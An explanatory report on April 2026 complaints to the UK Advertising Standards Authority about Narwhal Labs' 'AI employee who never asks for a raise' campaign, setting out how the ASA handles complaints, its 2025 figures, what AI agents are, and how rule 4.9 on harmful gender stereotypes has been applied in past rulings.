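# The Narwhal Labs "AI employee" advertisement and the complaints to the UK advertising regulator

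## What is known about the campaign and the complaints

In April 2026 the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), the United Kingdom's independent advertising regulator, received complaints about a Narwhal Labs campaign promoting an artificial intelligence (AI) "employee" who never asks for a raise. Critics called the campaign sexist.

Those are all the facts about the case on which this account can rely. It could not consult the advertisement, any press coverage of it or any ruling, so the following points remain unknown:

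- the full wording of the ad, and what images it used, if any
- where it ran, whether on posters, in print, online or elsewhere
- how it portrayed the "employee": as a woman, a man, a robot, a voice, a name or only a phrase
- what the product does
- how many complaints the ASA received, and whether the people who complained made the same charge as the critics
- why the critics thought the campaign sexist
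- how Narwhal Labs answered, if it did
- whether the ASA investigated, and what it decided

The charge of sexism depends on several of these details. If the line about pay rises appeared beside a photograph of a smiling young woman at a desk, many readers would take it to imply that other women at work make a fuss about money. Beside a company logo, it would read as a joke about the wage bill at the expense of staff in general. A woman's name or the pronoun "she" could have the same effect as the woman's photograph, while a photograph of a man would change the joke again. The critics' objections to sexism are some reason to suspect that the ad referred to women in some way, but they are weak evidence because a person could object to the words alone, given the history of women and pay. Nothing in the known facts shows that the "employee" was presented as a woman.

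### Who writes the rules, who applies them and who pays

The Committee of Advertising Practice (CAP), whose members represent advertisers, media owners and advertising agencies, writes the rules that the ASA applies. The industry created CAP in 1961 and with it the ASA, which CAP's chair, James Best, describes in the ASA and CAP's *Annual Report 2025* as "its judiciary and police force". CAP's rulebook for everything except television and radio is *The UK Code of Non-broadcast Advertising and Direct & Promotional Marketing* (2010), usually called the CAP Code. Broadcast ads have a separate code. The ASA regulates them day to day, while the communications regulator Ofcom keeps overall legal responsibility.

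The CAP Code covers posters, newspaper and magazine ads, cinema, paid online ads, and companies' marketing on their own websites and social media accounts. It does not cover press releases or editorial content. The Code therefore applies to the line about raises if it appeared on a billboard, but not if a Narwhal Labs executive said it only in a newspaper interview. The Code would normally cover an unpaid post on the company's own social media account if the company has a registered address in the UK. The likely buyers of an AI "employee" are businesses, but this does not affect whether the Code applies, because CAP defines a consumer as anyone likely to see the ad, "whether in the course of business or not".

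The intended audience still affects how the ASA reads an ad. Under the Code, it judges the probable impact of the whole ad in context, taking account of the medium, the likely audience and their likely response, and the kind of product. Claims can be visual or implied, and even a product's name can be a claim. In 2025 the ASA rejected complaints about an ad by the bank Barclays because, as the ASA and CAP explain, it was clearly advertising advisory services to businesses and made no claim about the bank's wider carbon footprint. The same approach would apply to a joke about pay. A personnel manager reading it in a trade magazine would have different things in mind from a commuter seeing it on a station wall. The regulator must also consider the picture beside the words.

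Advertisers pay for all this, mostly through a levy of 0.1% on what they spend on advertising space, or £1 on a £1,000 poster campaign. Media agencies add the levy to their invoices and pass it to separate finance boards, chiefly the Advertising Standards Board of Finance. According to the ASA's *Our funding*, neither the regulator nor the boards know which advertisers pay. The levy is voluntary, but advertisers who decline to pay it must still follow the Code and remain subject to the ASA's rulings. The ASA's *2025 Financial Report* (2026) puts the year's income at £12.573 million, of which £11.122 million came from the levy.

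The advertising industry writes the rules that the ASA enforces and funds their enforcement, which invites suspicion. The anonymous levy partly addresses this, because the ASA cannot favour the advertisers who pay if it does not know who they are. Anonymity does less to address the ASA's dependence on the industry as a whole, and it does not cover the large online platforms, several of which now contribute directly and by name. Online advertising makes up about 75% of UK ad spending, and much of it bypasses the agencies that collect the levy. According to Decision Marketing's *Tech giants cough up as ASA seeks funding overhaul*, a taskforce is designing a new funding model, and Google and Meta have given interim support. None of this is a reason to expect the ASA to treat Narwhal Labs gently or harshly.

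The Code does not have the force of law. When the ASA finds a breach, the advertiser must change or withdraw the ad, and most do. According to the ASA's *Self-regulation and co-regulation*, advertisers who persistently refuse can be referred to other bodies such as Trading Standards, the local authority services that enforce consumer law.

The complaints alone are weak evidence that the ad broke the rules. The ASA can act on a single complaint, and it does not treat a large number as proof of a breach. In 2025 it resolved more than 40,000 complaints about 25,397 ads. According to the ASA's *Complaints and investigations*, around 80% of complaints raise no issue under the rules. That figure covers all types of complaint and ad, so it cannot be used to estimate how likely the complaints about this ad are to raise one, but it shows why a headline about complaints to the regulator should not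 be read as a finding against the advertiser. The lack of a ruling would not clear the company either, because the ASA does not publish one when it settles a case informally.

### AI agents and AI "employees"

"AI employee" is a marketing name that sellers generally give to an AI agent, which is software built on an AI model that carries out tasks over several steps with limited supervision. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, gives the example of a person who tells an agent to plan and book a holiday. The agent breaks the goal into steps, such as choosing a destination, searching for accommodation and keeping within a budget. It then books the flights and the room through a web browser, saves the boarding passes and prepares an itinerary, whereas a simple chatbot would only suggest hotels.

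Some definitions of an AI agent are demanding. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents and included only systems with four properties. A system had to do most of a task independently, though it could rely on the user for critical decisions. It had to pursue a broad goal without step-by-step instructions, which in practice meant being able to reliably use software tools at least three times on its own initiative. It also had to be able to change things outside the conversation, and to cope with vague instructions and new tasks. A product that only drafted emails for a person to check and send would not qualify. It is not known whether Narwhal Labs' product would, and calling it an "employee" in an advertisement does not show that it meets these criteria.

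Such software is called an employee partly because of a real change in what it does. In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) describe a move from tools that wait for one user's instruction to systems that sit in a team's shared chats and documents, follow what is going on and act unprompted. Their study, carried out mostly by Google researchers, followed one such agent across more than 20 teams at a large technology company. The agent had its own account, to which teams could give the same access as a human colleague, and its developers gave it a friendly persona so that people would treat it as a teammate and not merely a tool. It could file software bugs and schedule meetings without being asked. "Teammate" is a fair shorthand for some of that. Qadri and colleagues use the word but state that they do not mean to imply personhood. They also cite a review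 of 53 experiments on human-AI teams by Hughes and Habli, who found that nearly half of the "teammate" research concerned something closer to an assistant, which acts only when a user prompts it.

Companies also use the term "AI employee" because it helps sell software. DataRobot, which sells AI software to businesses, pitches "AI employees" in *Digital coworkers* as a way to extend a firm's capacity and make its work more consistent. The word "employee" also encourages buyers to compare the price with a salary instead of with other software, and a line about raises makes that comparison explicit. Axios' *The AI personification trap* (2025) observes that people find it natural to think of AI programs as new recruits because they first encountered the technology as a helpful conversation partner, but argues that an agent is no more a "worker" than a typewriter is. O'Donnell (2026), in *AI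 agents are not your "coworkers"*, calls the label "a branding exercise".

Calling an AI system an "employee" has no legal effect. Section 230 of the Employment Rights Act 1996 defines an employee as an individual who has entered into or works under a contract of employment. The Law Commission notes that AI systems have no legal personality, so they cannot make their own contracts. They also receive no wages that could be raised.

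Companies have nevertheless adopted the label. Emma Wiles of Boston University and colleagues surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance in the United States, Canada and the European Union. Krass reports in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* that 31% said their organisations already framed AI as a teammate or employee, and 23% said their companies listed AI agents on organisation or work charts. The survey did not cover the UK, but it suggests that Narwhal Labs' use of the word "employee" was ordinary for 2026.

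Wiles and colleagues also tested whether the word changes how people behave. They gave managers 20 minutes to review five documents containing errors. They told one group that an unnamed AI tool had produced the documents, another that a human colleague named Alex had, and a third that an AI team member named Alex-3 had. O'Donnell and BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) both report that managers caught 18% fewer errors when they believed that an AI employee had done the work. Krass adds that the differences across the whole sample were mostly too small to be statistically significant, which the other two accounts omit. The marked effect appeared among managers whose organisations already had AI "employees", who checked the work of Alex-3 16% less intensively than that of the unnamed tool. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that the label can matter in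 organisations that already use it, but poor evidence that passers-by who see a poster will think differently about software.

### Three separate questions

A campaign like this one raises three separate questions: whether it broke the advertising rules, whether it was sexist, and whether its claim about the product was true. Different people answer these questions using different tests, but people who argue about such campaigns tend to treat them as one.

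The ASA's Council decides whether an ad broke the rules by applying the wording of the Code. Rule 4.1 forbids anything likely to cause "serious or widespread offence" and requires particular care over sex and gender, among other characteristics. Under the same rule, an ad "may be distasteful without necessarily breaching" it. According to the ASA's *Offence use of stereotypes*, rule 4.9 has since June 2019 barred gender stereotypes that are likely to cause harm, or serious or widespread offence. The Code also states that the ASA does not arbitrate between conflicting ideologies and will not use the Code to restrict free speech unjustifiably. If the Council found no breach, it would have decided that the ad fell below the Code's thresholds for harm and offence, which would not settle whether the ad was sexist.

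No official body decides whether an ad is sexist in the ordinary sense of the word. That judgement depends on what the ad conveyed about women and whether it demeaned them, and the details needed to make it are missing here. The number of people offended is not enough to decide the question. An ad could demean women but offend few people if most viewers were used to such jokes. Many people could also be offended by an ad only because it made light of replacing staff.

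"Never asks for a raise" is literally true of any software. The line also suggests that the product can do an employee's job, or that its cost will stay the same, and either suggestion might be false. A supplier can raise the subscription price, for example. Advertisers must hold evidence for their claims before they publish them, and the ASA and CAP confirm that the Codes apply in full to "ads for AI". They are also considering how consumers interpret claims about what AI can do, and whether some of those claims could cause harm.

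Whether the ad insults women is a separate question from whether it exaggerates what the software does. The ASA could uphold a complaint against Narwhal Labs for overstating the product's abilities without addressing sexism. Whether a ruling on the campaign counts for or against the critics therefore depends partly on which rule it cites.

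## How the regulator handles a complaint

Most complaints to the ASA never lead to a ruling. Its staff sort them, close the great majority within a few weeks, and send a small fraction to the Council, a jury of 12 members. The ASA's *Non-broadcast Complaint Handling Procedures* sets out the steps. A revised edition took effect on 29 May 2026, according to the ASA's *Updates to complaint handling procedures*, so the April complaints about Narwhal Labs seem to have arrived under the previous edition, dated August 2024. Both editions follow the same sequence, but some of their differences affect what an outsider can infer about a case.

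### Receipt and first checks

Complaining is free. A complainant should send the ad and say where and when it appeared. If it was online, they should include the web address and a screenshot. If the ad has since changed and nobody kept a copy, the ASA may be unable to act. The complaint must usually arrive within three months of the ad's last appearance and should make no more than three points. The ASA can add its own points, so a complaint solely about sexism could lead it to also examine what the product can do.

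The ASA does not normally identify members of the public who complain, but it does name campaign groups, trade bodies and, under the May revision, individuals with a public profile relevant to the complaint. A competitor must agree to be named and must normally write to the advertiser first, allowing five working days for a reply. A rival seller of AI agents would therefore normally have had to contact Narwhal Labs before complaining, but an offended commuter would not.

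Staff then check whether the material falls within the scope of the Code. If it does not, they aim to close the case within ten working days and, where they can, refer the complaint to a more suitable body.

If an ad is within scope and appears to have broken the Code, staff apply four "prioritisation principles". They consider what harm has occurred or might occur, weigh the risk of acting against the risk of doing nothing, estimate the likely impact of acting, and decide what resources would be proportionate to the problem. They can revisit this assessment at any time during the case. For example, staff might send only a letter of advice about an ad that probably broke the rule on gender stereotypes if the campaign had finished and few people had seen it. The ASA's *Performance against our 2025 objectives* gives average costs of £62 for a case closed without investigation, £325 for an informal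 investigation and £1,227 for a formal one, which help to explain this caution.

### Cases that end without a ruling

The most common outcome is "no additional investigation". Under the May revision, staff close a case this way if the ad does not appear to breach the Code or if further action would be disproportionate. The August 2024 edition limited this category to ads that "clearly do not breach the Code", so a closure in early May 2026 would have implied that staff saw no breach, whereas in June staff could have closed a case because they had doubts about the ad but thought it not worth pursuing. Staff can also pass a clear-cut breach to the ASA's Compliance team, which enforces the rules, without investigating the complaint. People who complain online get an automatic reference number and usually hear nothing more if staff close the case at this stage.

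Staff sometimes ask the Council to decide not to investigate. According to the August 2024 edition, this was most likely in cases involving "subjective, interpretative issues". That description would fit a dispute over whether a joke about pay is a joke about women. If the Council agrees there is no case to answer, the ASA writes to the advertiser and the complainant. If the Council disagrees, it can order an investigation. For 2025, the ASA reports 56% satisfaction among complainants when the Council decides not to investigate, compared with 68% for informal investigations and 77% for formal ones.

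The ASA sends an advertiser an advice notice when staff see a possible breach that they do not think worth investigating. The notice explains the problem and how to comply, but the ASA does not ask for an assurance that the ad will change, so the advertiser could leave it running.

In an informal investigation the ASA does ask for that assurance. Once the advertiser agrees to amend or withdraw the ad, the ASA closes the case and publishes the advertiser's name on its website, without a reasoned ruling. The ASA says it prefers "to work by persuasion and consensus" and regards this route as more suitable in many cases. It may choose it, for example, because the advertiser has already fixed the problem, the complaints are too few or too minor to justify a formal case, the advertiser has shown no pattern of unwillingness to comply, or there is no pressing need to establish a policy on the issue.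 If the ASA wanted a precedent on ads for AI "employees", it would have a reason to investigate formally even if Narwhal Labs offered to withdraw the ad.

### A formal investigation

A formal investigation begins with a letter to the advertiser that summarises the complaint and identifies the relevant rules. The ASA may include a provisional view on whether it is likely to uphold the complaint. The advertiser has five working days to reply in a standard harm and offence case and seven in other cases. Extensions are rarely longer than another five working days. In harm and offence cases, the ASA also sends the summary to the media that carried the ad and may invite their comments. It can direct an advertiser to suspend an ad during the investigation, but only in exceptional circumstances, particularly where the ad is likely to cause public harm.

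The ASA's staff then write a draft recommendation. They describe the ad, the issue and the arguments, and recommend, with reasons, whether to uphold the complaint in full, in part or not at all. The advertiser and the main complainant normally have five working days to comment. They can introduce new evidence or arguments at this stage only if they could not reasonably have foreseen the need for them earlier. An advertiser must make its full defence by this point even if the draft is in its favour, because the Council may disagree with the staff.

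The Council decides from written documents, without a hearing. Two-thirds of its members have no background in the advertising industry. The Council can accept the recommendation, reach a different decision or ask for more investigation. Staff may have asked it earlier for an informal view on how people are likely to interpret the ad. That view could be useful in a case that depends on what a joke implies, but it does not bind the Council when it rules.

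If the Council finds a breach, the ASA asks the advertiser for an assurance that it will take the necessary action, such as withdrawing the ad. The ASA usually publishes the ruling within 14 calendar days of the Council's decision and keeps it on its website for five years. Accredited journalists can read it under embargo from the Monday before publication.

Either side can then ask for an independent review within 21 days of the letter notifying them of the decision. The ASA and CAP say that Sarah Munby recently became the Independent Reviewer. The Reviewer considers three grounds: new evidence that the party could not reasonably have supplied earlier, a substantial flaw in the decision, or a substantial flaw in the process. Since May 2026, the Reviewer has been able to decline a request that meets one of these grounds if the outcome would very probably be much the same. The ruling normally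 stands during the review. The Reviewer can send a case back to the Council but cannot overrule it.

Independent review is available only for decisions of the Council. If staff close a complaint on their own authority, the complainant can use the ASA's service complaints procedure instead. Staff close most cases themselves, so most dissatisfied complainants have no right to an independent review.

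### Target times and a dated example

The ASA sets itself a target time for each outcome, counted in working days from when it receives the complaint. The table below applies the May 2026 targets to a complaint assumed to have arrived on Wednesday 15 April 2026. Only the month of the actual complaints about Narwhal Labs is known. The count starts the day after the complaint arrives and excludes weekends and the bank holidays of 4 May, 25 May and 31 August.

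| Outcome | Target in working days | Target date |
|---|---|---|
| Outside remit | 10 | 29 April |
| No additional investigation | 15 | 7 May |
| No additional investigation after Council decision | 20 | 14 May |
| Advice notice | 25 | 21 May |
| Informal investigation | 35 | 5 June |
| Formal investigation, standard harm and offence | 60 | 10 July |
| Formal investigation, complex harm and offence, or any other issue | 115 | 28 September |

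The August 2024 edition had the same targets up to the informal investigation, but it gave 60 working days for every formal harm and offence case and 115 for everything else. The May revision added a separate class of "complex" harm and offence cases without defining the word. A formal case about sexism that began in April therefore started with a target date of 10 July, while one about exaggerated claims for the software would have had until 28 September under either edition. The ASA did not announce any special arrangement for cases already open on 29 May, so a sexism case that staff regarded as complex might have moved to the September date.

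All these dates have now passed, but that does not show what happened, because they are targets that the ASA aims to meet in 80% of cases. According to the ASA's *2025 complaints and cases in context*, it met them in 89% of formal non-broadcast cases in 2025, so about one in nine ran late. A case can also finish early, or change course if the advertiser agrees to withdraw the ad. If the ASA had still published no ruling by December 2026, it would become more likely that the case had closed without one, but a formal case could still be running late.

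The time from an ad's publication to a ruling is longer than the targets suggest, because the targets count only from the complaint. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *A visual guide to ASA rulings* (2025) reports that it averaged 167 days in the third quarter of 2025. That average covers all kinds of case and isn't measured in working days from the complaint, as the targets are, so it is only a rough guide to how long a ruling on an offensive ad would take.

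### What the press office tells journalists

Journalists regularly ask the ASA whether it has received complaints, typically about high-profile campaigns. Under both editions of the procedures, the press office will tell them how many complaints it has received, where the ad appeared, what kind of complaints they were (misleading or offensive, for example) and what stage the case has reached, such as "complaints received", "under initial assessment" or "referred for investigation".

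The press can report that the ASA has received complaints before anyone at the regulator has assessed them. The ASA would confirm receiving complaints in the same way whether it went on to clear the ad within a fortnight or eventually banned it. In the Narwhal Labs case, the only established fact about the regulator's part is that complaints reached it in April, which does not show whether it has assessed them or what it will decide.

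The later stages of a case produce less news. The ASA's press office will not confirm that a complaint has been referred for investigation until the ASA has told the advertiser, and after confirming an investigation it makes no further comment until the ruling is published. A long silence may mean only that an investigation is under way. If the ASA settles the case informally, the press office will describe the complaint and confirm that the advertiser agreed to change or withdraw the ad, but only if asked, so the outcome may go unreported even if the complaints made headlines.

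### The 2025 figures

The ASA's work in 2025 led advertisers to amend or remove 22,383 ads. That total includes ads the ASA found through its own monitoring, for which an AI system scanned nearly 60 million online ads during the year. Dividing it by the 25,397 ads about which the ASA resolved complaints therefore doesn't give a success rate for complaints. The ASA closed 87% of its resolved cases without investigating them.

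Prescription-only medicines appear to account for most of the amended or removed ads, as the ASA gives a separate figure of only 399 for all other ads. That is far fewer than the 2,728 informal cases in which it reports taking action, so the two counts must use different definitions, which is another reason not to combine them.

The outcomes for non-broadcast cases alone were as follows.

| Outcome in 2025 | Complaints | Cases | Share of cases |
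|---|---|---|---|
| Not investigated | 21,265 | 18,129 | 85.3% |
| Informal investigation | 3,106 | 2,766 | 13.0% |
| Formal: upheld in full or in part | 363 | 263 | 1.2% |
| Formal: not upheld | 87 | 27 | 0.1% |
| Formal: withdrawn | 72 | 68 | 0.3% |

The informal row probably includes advice notices, because the ASA groups the two together when it reports turnaround times.

The Council upheld 263 (91%) of the 290 non-broadcast cases it decided. Other counts of published rulings give similarly high figures. Taylor Wessing's *Advertising Quarterly* (2025) found that the ASA upheld complaints in full in 94% of 71 rulings between mid-August and mid-November 2025, compared with 82% in the previous quarter. These figures cover only complaints that reached a ruling, so they may overstate how often complaints to the ASA succeed.

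The share is high because staff filter complaints before they reach the Council. They remove those that raise no issue, which are the most likely to fail, and settle many of the plausible ones with advertisers who are willing to change their ads. Taylor Wessing leaves 112 informally resolved complaints out of its figures for the later period because the ASA does not publish the details. The Council is left with a small group of cases in which staff suspected a breach and thought a ruling worth the expense. Of the 298 rulings that the ASA published in 2025, 68 came from cases identified by its own data science team rather than by the public.

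The upheld share therefore describes cases that reach a ruling and is of little use in predicting what will happen to a new complaint. The Council upheld about one in 80 of all the non-broadcast cases resolved in 2025. That figure is a better starting point, but still a poor guide to a complaint about sexism, because most non-broadcast cases concern something else. Misleading claims made up 70% of the issues that the ASA recorded in those cases, and offence only 5%. The Council can find a claim misleading simply because the advertiser has no evidence for it, whereas a decision on offence requires it to judge how people are likely to react.

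These figures also give no evidence that a large number of complaints makes a ruling against the advertiser more likely. The non-broadcast ads that the Council cleared had attracted an average of 3.2 complaints each, compared with 1.4 for those it ruled against. With only 27 cleared cases, one or two ads that drew many complaints could account for the difference.

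## When a gender stereotype breaks the advertising rules

The ASA will usually assess a complaint that an ad is sexist under rule 4.9. The rule, as worded in CAP's *Harm and Offence*, bars gender stereotypes that are "likely to cause harm, or serious or widespread offence". A gender stereotype is a role or characteristic that people usually associate with one gender. Rule 4.14 of the broadcast code has the same wording, so a ruling on a TV ad is a fair guide to how the ASA would treat a poster.

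Before this rule took effect in 2019, the ASA could apply only its general rules on offence and social responsibility to stereotypes, and it let many of them pass. IBTimes UK's *Watchdog pulls the plug on sexism in British adverts* mentions complaints about an Aptamil baby milk ad in which girls grew up to be ballerinas and boys engineers. The ASA took no action on complaints of that kind because the ads did not breach the guidelines at the time.

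In July 2017 the ASA published *Depictions, Perceptions and Harm*, a review of the evidence on gender stereotypes in advertising. CAP and its counterpart for television and radio, the Broadcast Committee of Advertising Practice (BCAP), then drafted a specific rule, consulted on it, and announced it in December 2018. It took effect on 14 June 2019. In their *Regulatory Statement* (2018), the committees accept that harmful stereotypes are not endemic in advertising and that ads are only one influence among many. They argue that a targeted rule is still a proportionate response to inequalities such as the shortage of women in corporate leadership, science and engineering. Some respondents to the consultation wanted the committees to require progressive portrayals of men and women. The committees refused because the Codes exist to prevent ads that harm, mislead or offend, and because quotas could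 infringe commercial free speech.

### Harm and offence

An ad can break rule 4.9 by causing harm or by causing serious or widespread offence. Offence concerns how people react to the ad, while harm concerns the ideas it reinforces. CAP and BCAP's *Advertising guidance on depicting gender stereotypes likely to cause harm* explains that some stereotypes strengthen people's beliefs about how they and others should look and behave because of their gender, which can lower their self-esteem and limit their aspirations and progress, including at work.

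A 2009 case shows why the difference matters. A television ad for HomePride oven cleaner said the product made cleaning "so easy even a man can do it". *Oven cleaner ad 'not sexist' says watchdog* (DIY Week, 2009) reports that 673 people complained, some of them because the joke implied that cleaning was a woman's job. The ASA accepted that some viewers might find the humour in poor taste, but cleared the ad because it thought serious or widespread offence was unlikely. CAP and BCAP's guidance now gives almost the same phrase as an example of what is likely to be unacceptable. Under rule 4.9, a joke can be in breach if it reinforces a harmful idea about what men and women can do, even if it seriously offends hardly anyone, so the change does not necessarily mean that viewers became more sensitive.

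The harm ground also makes the number of complaints less important. The ASA published its first two rulings against ads under the new rules on 14 August 2019. Advanced Television's *First UK ads banned for gender stereotyping* (2019) reports that 128 people complained about one of them, for Philadelphia cheese. The other, for a Volkswagen car, drew three complaints.

Rule 4.1, the general rule on offence, applies alongside rule 4.9. An ad that demeans women can break both, or only rule 4.9 if the ASA bases its decision on harm.

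### What the guidance allows

Rule 4.9 does not ban gender stereotypes as such. CAP and BCAP say that an ad may show a woman cleaning the house, a man doing DIY, an assertive man or a woman who is sensitive to other people's needs. The trouble starts if the ad suggests that a stereotypical role or characteristic is:

- always uniquely associated with one gender
- the only option available to one gender
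- never carried out or displayed by another gender

An ad can suggest any of these without stating it. In one of the committees' examples, a man sits with his feet up while his family makes a mess that a woman alone must clean up. Other examples are a woman who fails to park a car because she is a woman, and a man who is mocked for doing something stereotypically female. The committees also advise particular care with ads that directly contrast a male stereotype with a female one.

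The guidance explicitly allows advertisers to feature only one gender, so a poster can show a woman without also showing a man. It also allows them to show glamorous or successful people, and to use a stereotype to challenge its negative effects.

The ASA considers the whole ad in context. It is likely to consider a stereotype from the perspective of the people being stereotyped. For a joke about women at work, that means asking how working women would take it, even if the ad was aimed mostly at male buyers. The committees add that humour or "banter" is unlikely to excuse an unacceptable depiction. Another stereotype in the same ad, such as one about age or race, can make the problem worse.

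The guidance does not bind the ASA's Council, which can rule against an ad even if the ad follows the guidance.

### The "girl boss" poster

The ruling closest in subject to an ad for office software concerned PeoplePerHour, a website where businesses hire freelancers. In November 2019 the company ran a poster on the London Underground showing a woman and the words "You do the girl boss thing. We'll do the SEO thing". SEO, or search engine optimisation, means making a website appear higher in search results. Nineteen people complained that the poster patronised women who run businesses and implied that women lacked technical skill.

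PeoplePerHour told the ASA it had meant to celebrate entrepreneurs, who often struggle to grow a business while dealing with small daily tasks. It said "girl boss" referred to a book, a movement in popular culture and a professional network. The company and its agency said they had not considered that adding the word "thing" could make the phrase sound patronising. They accepted that the poster might unintentionally come across as sexist, removed the word "girl" and published an apology. Global, which owned the advertising space, said its copy team had reviewed the ad and not expected it to cause offence. Global had since trained the team and said it would not run the poster again.

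The ASA upheld the complaints in January 2020. It started from what it called a well-established stereotype that men are better suited than women to authority in business. Writing "girl boss" instead of "boss" implied that the woman's gender was relevant to how she did the job, and that a female boss was an exception. Calling an adult woman a "girl" made her seem a novelty who was playing at the role. The ASA acknowledged the reference to popular culture but thought many people who saw the poster would not know it.

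The ASA then considered the second sentence, which does not mention gender. Because the first sentence did, it thought people would take "We'll do the SEO thing" to mean that female bosses in particular needed help with technology. This reinforced another well-established stereotype, that women are not skilled with technology. The ASA found a breach of only rule 4.9 and told the company not to use the ad again in that form.

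PeoplePerHour's good intentions and apology did not change the result. Its poster broke the rules without saying anything openly hostile about women, and a neutral claim about a business service became part of the problem because of the words next to it. The case is less useful to someone who objects to the line "never asks for a raise" on its own, because PeoplePerHour's poster named a gender in its text and the company could correct that by deleting one word.

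A 2026 ruling depended even more clearly on wording. An Amazon listing for a radiator shelf included a picture of the installation steps, headed "Easy to install", with the line "Girls can also install it easily" underneath. One person complained. The ASA considered that customers would take "girls" to mean women in general, and would understand the line to mean that putting up a shelf was normally a man's job and that it was surprising for a woman to manage it. It found that the listing broke rules 4.1 and 4.9. The seller replaced similar language elsewhere with phrases such as "Easy to install, even for beginners", which makes the same selling point without referring to gender.

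### Why some ads pass and others fail

The Philadelphia ad, made by Mondelez, showed two new fathers choosing lunch from a restaurant conveyor belt. They became so distracted that the belt carried their babies away. The fathers retrieved them and one said, "Let's not tell mum." Mondelez told the ASA that it had chosen fathers to avoid the stereotype of mothers doing all the childcare, and that the joke would work equally well with the genders reversed. Clearcast, which checks television ads before broadcast, thought the ad showed tired new parents having a brief lapse of concentration.

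The ASA accepted that the ad was light-hearted and that viewers could see it as a comment on inexperienced parents of either sex. But a mother handed over one of the babies at the start, and the last line suggested that she would disapprove. Because of those details, the ASA thought the ad implied that the men had failed because they were men. The humour did not help Mondelez because it depended on the audience recognising the stereotype.

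Volkswagen's ad was about adapting to challenges. It showed a man and a sleeping woman in a tent fixed to a cliff, two male astronauts, a male para-athlete doing the long jump, and a woman reading on a bench beside a pram as an electric car passed quietly. Volkswagen argued that caring for a new baby was also a great adaptation, and that the woman on the cliff was in as extreme a place as the astronauts. The ASA replied that many viewers would not notice that one of the climbers was a woman, and would see men doing extraordinary things and a woman looking after a child. It concluded that the ad gave the impression that these roles belonged exclusively to one gender.

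On the same day, the ASA rejected complaints about an ad for Buxton bottled water that featured a female ballet dancer, a male drummer and a male rower. The ASA agreed that each activity was stereotypically associated with the character's gender. According to CAP, the ASA cleared the ad because it showed all three skills as equally difficult and the characters as equally driven and talented. Buxton's dancer was in a traditional role, like Volkswagen's mother, but the ad celebrated her drive and talent along with the men's. The Volkswagen ad showed only the men achieving something and used the mother mainly to show how quiet the car was.

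An advertiser cannot avoid this problem just by adding somebody of the other gender. After the ASA ruled against a television ad for its cleaning tool in 2021, John Mills Ltd, which trades as JML, made a new version in which a man demonstrated the product. The ASA upheld a complaint about that version too, in March 2024. Women talked about using the tool to clean their own homes, but the man appeared only as an employee explaining how it worked, so he did not counter the stereotype that cleaning is women's work. A female co-presenter also watched and assisted him, which the ASA thought reinforced the stereotype that it was a woman's role to assist men.

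The ASA's decision to reject complaints about a Foster's lager ad is harder to reconcile with its other decisions. In the radio ad, two presenters advised a caller on how to delay moving in with his girlfriend. The law firm Lewis Silkin quotes them suggesting that he claim his home needs renovating and wear a toolbelt whenever he sees her, even to go salsa dancing. Three people complained that the ad showed men avoiding commitment and women desperate to settle down. The ASA acknowledged that both were established stereotypes. But according to CAP, the ASA thought listeners would recognise a self-aware parody, because the characters came from a long-running campaign and their advice was absurd. It concluded that the ad did not suggest that all men or all women were like this.

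Mondelez could have made much the same defence. Babies circling a restaurant on a conveyor belt are no more realistic than a toolbelt at a salsa class, and the company did argue that the situation was surreal. One difference is that the Foster's audience already knew the characters as fools whose advice nobody should follow, whereas the two fathers were strangers who could stand for fathers in general. That distinction is real but fine, and another Council might have drawn it elsewhere. In the rulings against PeoplePerHour, Mondelez, Volkswagen and JML, the ASA cites no research on how audiences understood the ads and relies on its own judgment of what viewers are likely to think. The decided cases are therefore more useful for showing which details matter than for predicting the result when some details count against an ad and others count in its favour.

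### Characters who are not people

In the ASA's view, the picture in an ad for an AI "employee" can stereotype women even though software has no gender. The ASA has rejected the opposite argument in several cases about drawn and computer-generated characters.

In May 2021 the ASA ruled against GOAT Company, which had advertised the online game *King's Throne: Game of Lust* before a YouTube video about painting figurines. The ad showed two animated women in see-through lingerie bouncing to music. The ASA found that it presented women as objects to titillate viewers, and that it was likely to cause serious offence and to do harm through a gender stereotype. It applied rule 4.9 to the cartoon without discussing whether the characters were real. The ruling concerned sexual objectification, so it does not settle whether an AI "employee" shown as a fully clothed animated assistant could break the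 rule through her attitude to work.

Later cases involved less human characters. In 2022 the ASA considered an ad for a computer game that featured an anime-style figure with a tail and rabbit-like ears. According to CAP, the ASA decided that she "still recognisably represented a young woman or girl" and that the ad portrayed her as a sexual object and a helpless victim. By the same reasoning, a robot with a woman's face and voice might count as a depiction of a woman.

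Most of the rulings on AI characters also concern sex. An ad for the chatbot app SoulTalk, seen in January 2026, showed the text "AI assistant wants to send you a photo" over AI-generated images of women in sexually suggestive poses. The ASA upheld a complaint under rules 4.1 and 4.9. It also upheld a complaint about an ad for a game app whose AI characters had labels including "Nurse" and "Career Women". The ASA noted that all the characters were female, with very large breasts and tight clothing, so the job titles were not the main issue.

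The ruling closest to the case of a compliant AI worker came in August 2026 (UKTN, 2026), four months after the complaints about Narwhal Labs. It concerned EverAI's ad for Candy AI, an app for creating an "AI girlfriend". In the ad, a woman told viewers that they could choose how the girlfriend looked and "control her". She also said that the girlfriend "will do anything for you" and "never ignores and always wants your attention".

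EverAI told the ASA that "control her" referred to customising the character through menus. It said the ad contained no sexualised imagery and showed a range of personalities. It also said the message did not depend on the character being a woman, because it sold the same product to people of all sexual orientations. The company said it had removed the ad and planned to change the phrase to something like "control your experiences".

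The ASA accepted that the ad promoted an AI-generated character "rather than a real woman", but thought consumers would still see the character as an idealised romantic partner. The ad presented her as desirable because she was always available, could be controlled and would always comply. This reinforced the harmful stereotype that women should be submissive and compliant to men's needs. The ASA also found that the ad reduced women to objects and broke rules 1.3 (on social responsibility), 4.1 and 4.9.

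The EverAI ruling goes further than the GOAT ruling because part of the objection was to the character's obedience. Critics of a female AI "employee" could argue that if people see an AI girlfriend as an ideal partner, they might also see an AI "employee" with a woman's face as an ideal female worker, and read "never asks for a raise" as a description of how such a worker behaves. This argument is weaker because employees can be of either sex and an employer wants low costs from all of them, whereas a girlfriend is female by definition and the EverAI ad was about what a man might want from her. The EverAI ruling also involved objectification and an explicit offer of control, so it does not show that submissiveness alone would have been enough to break the rules.

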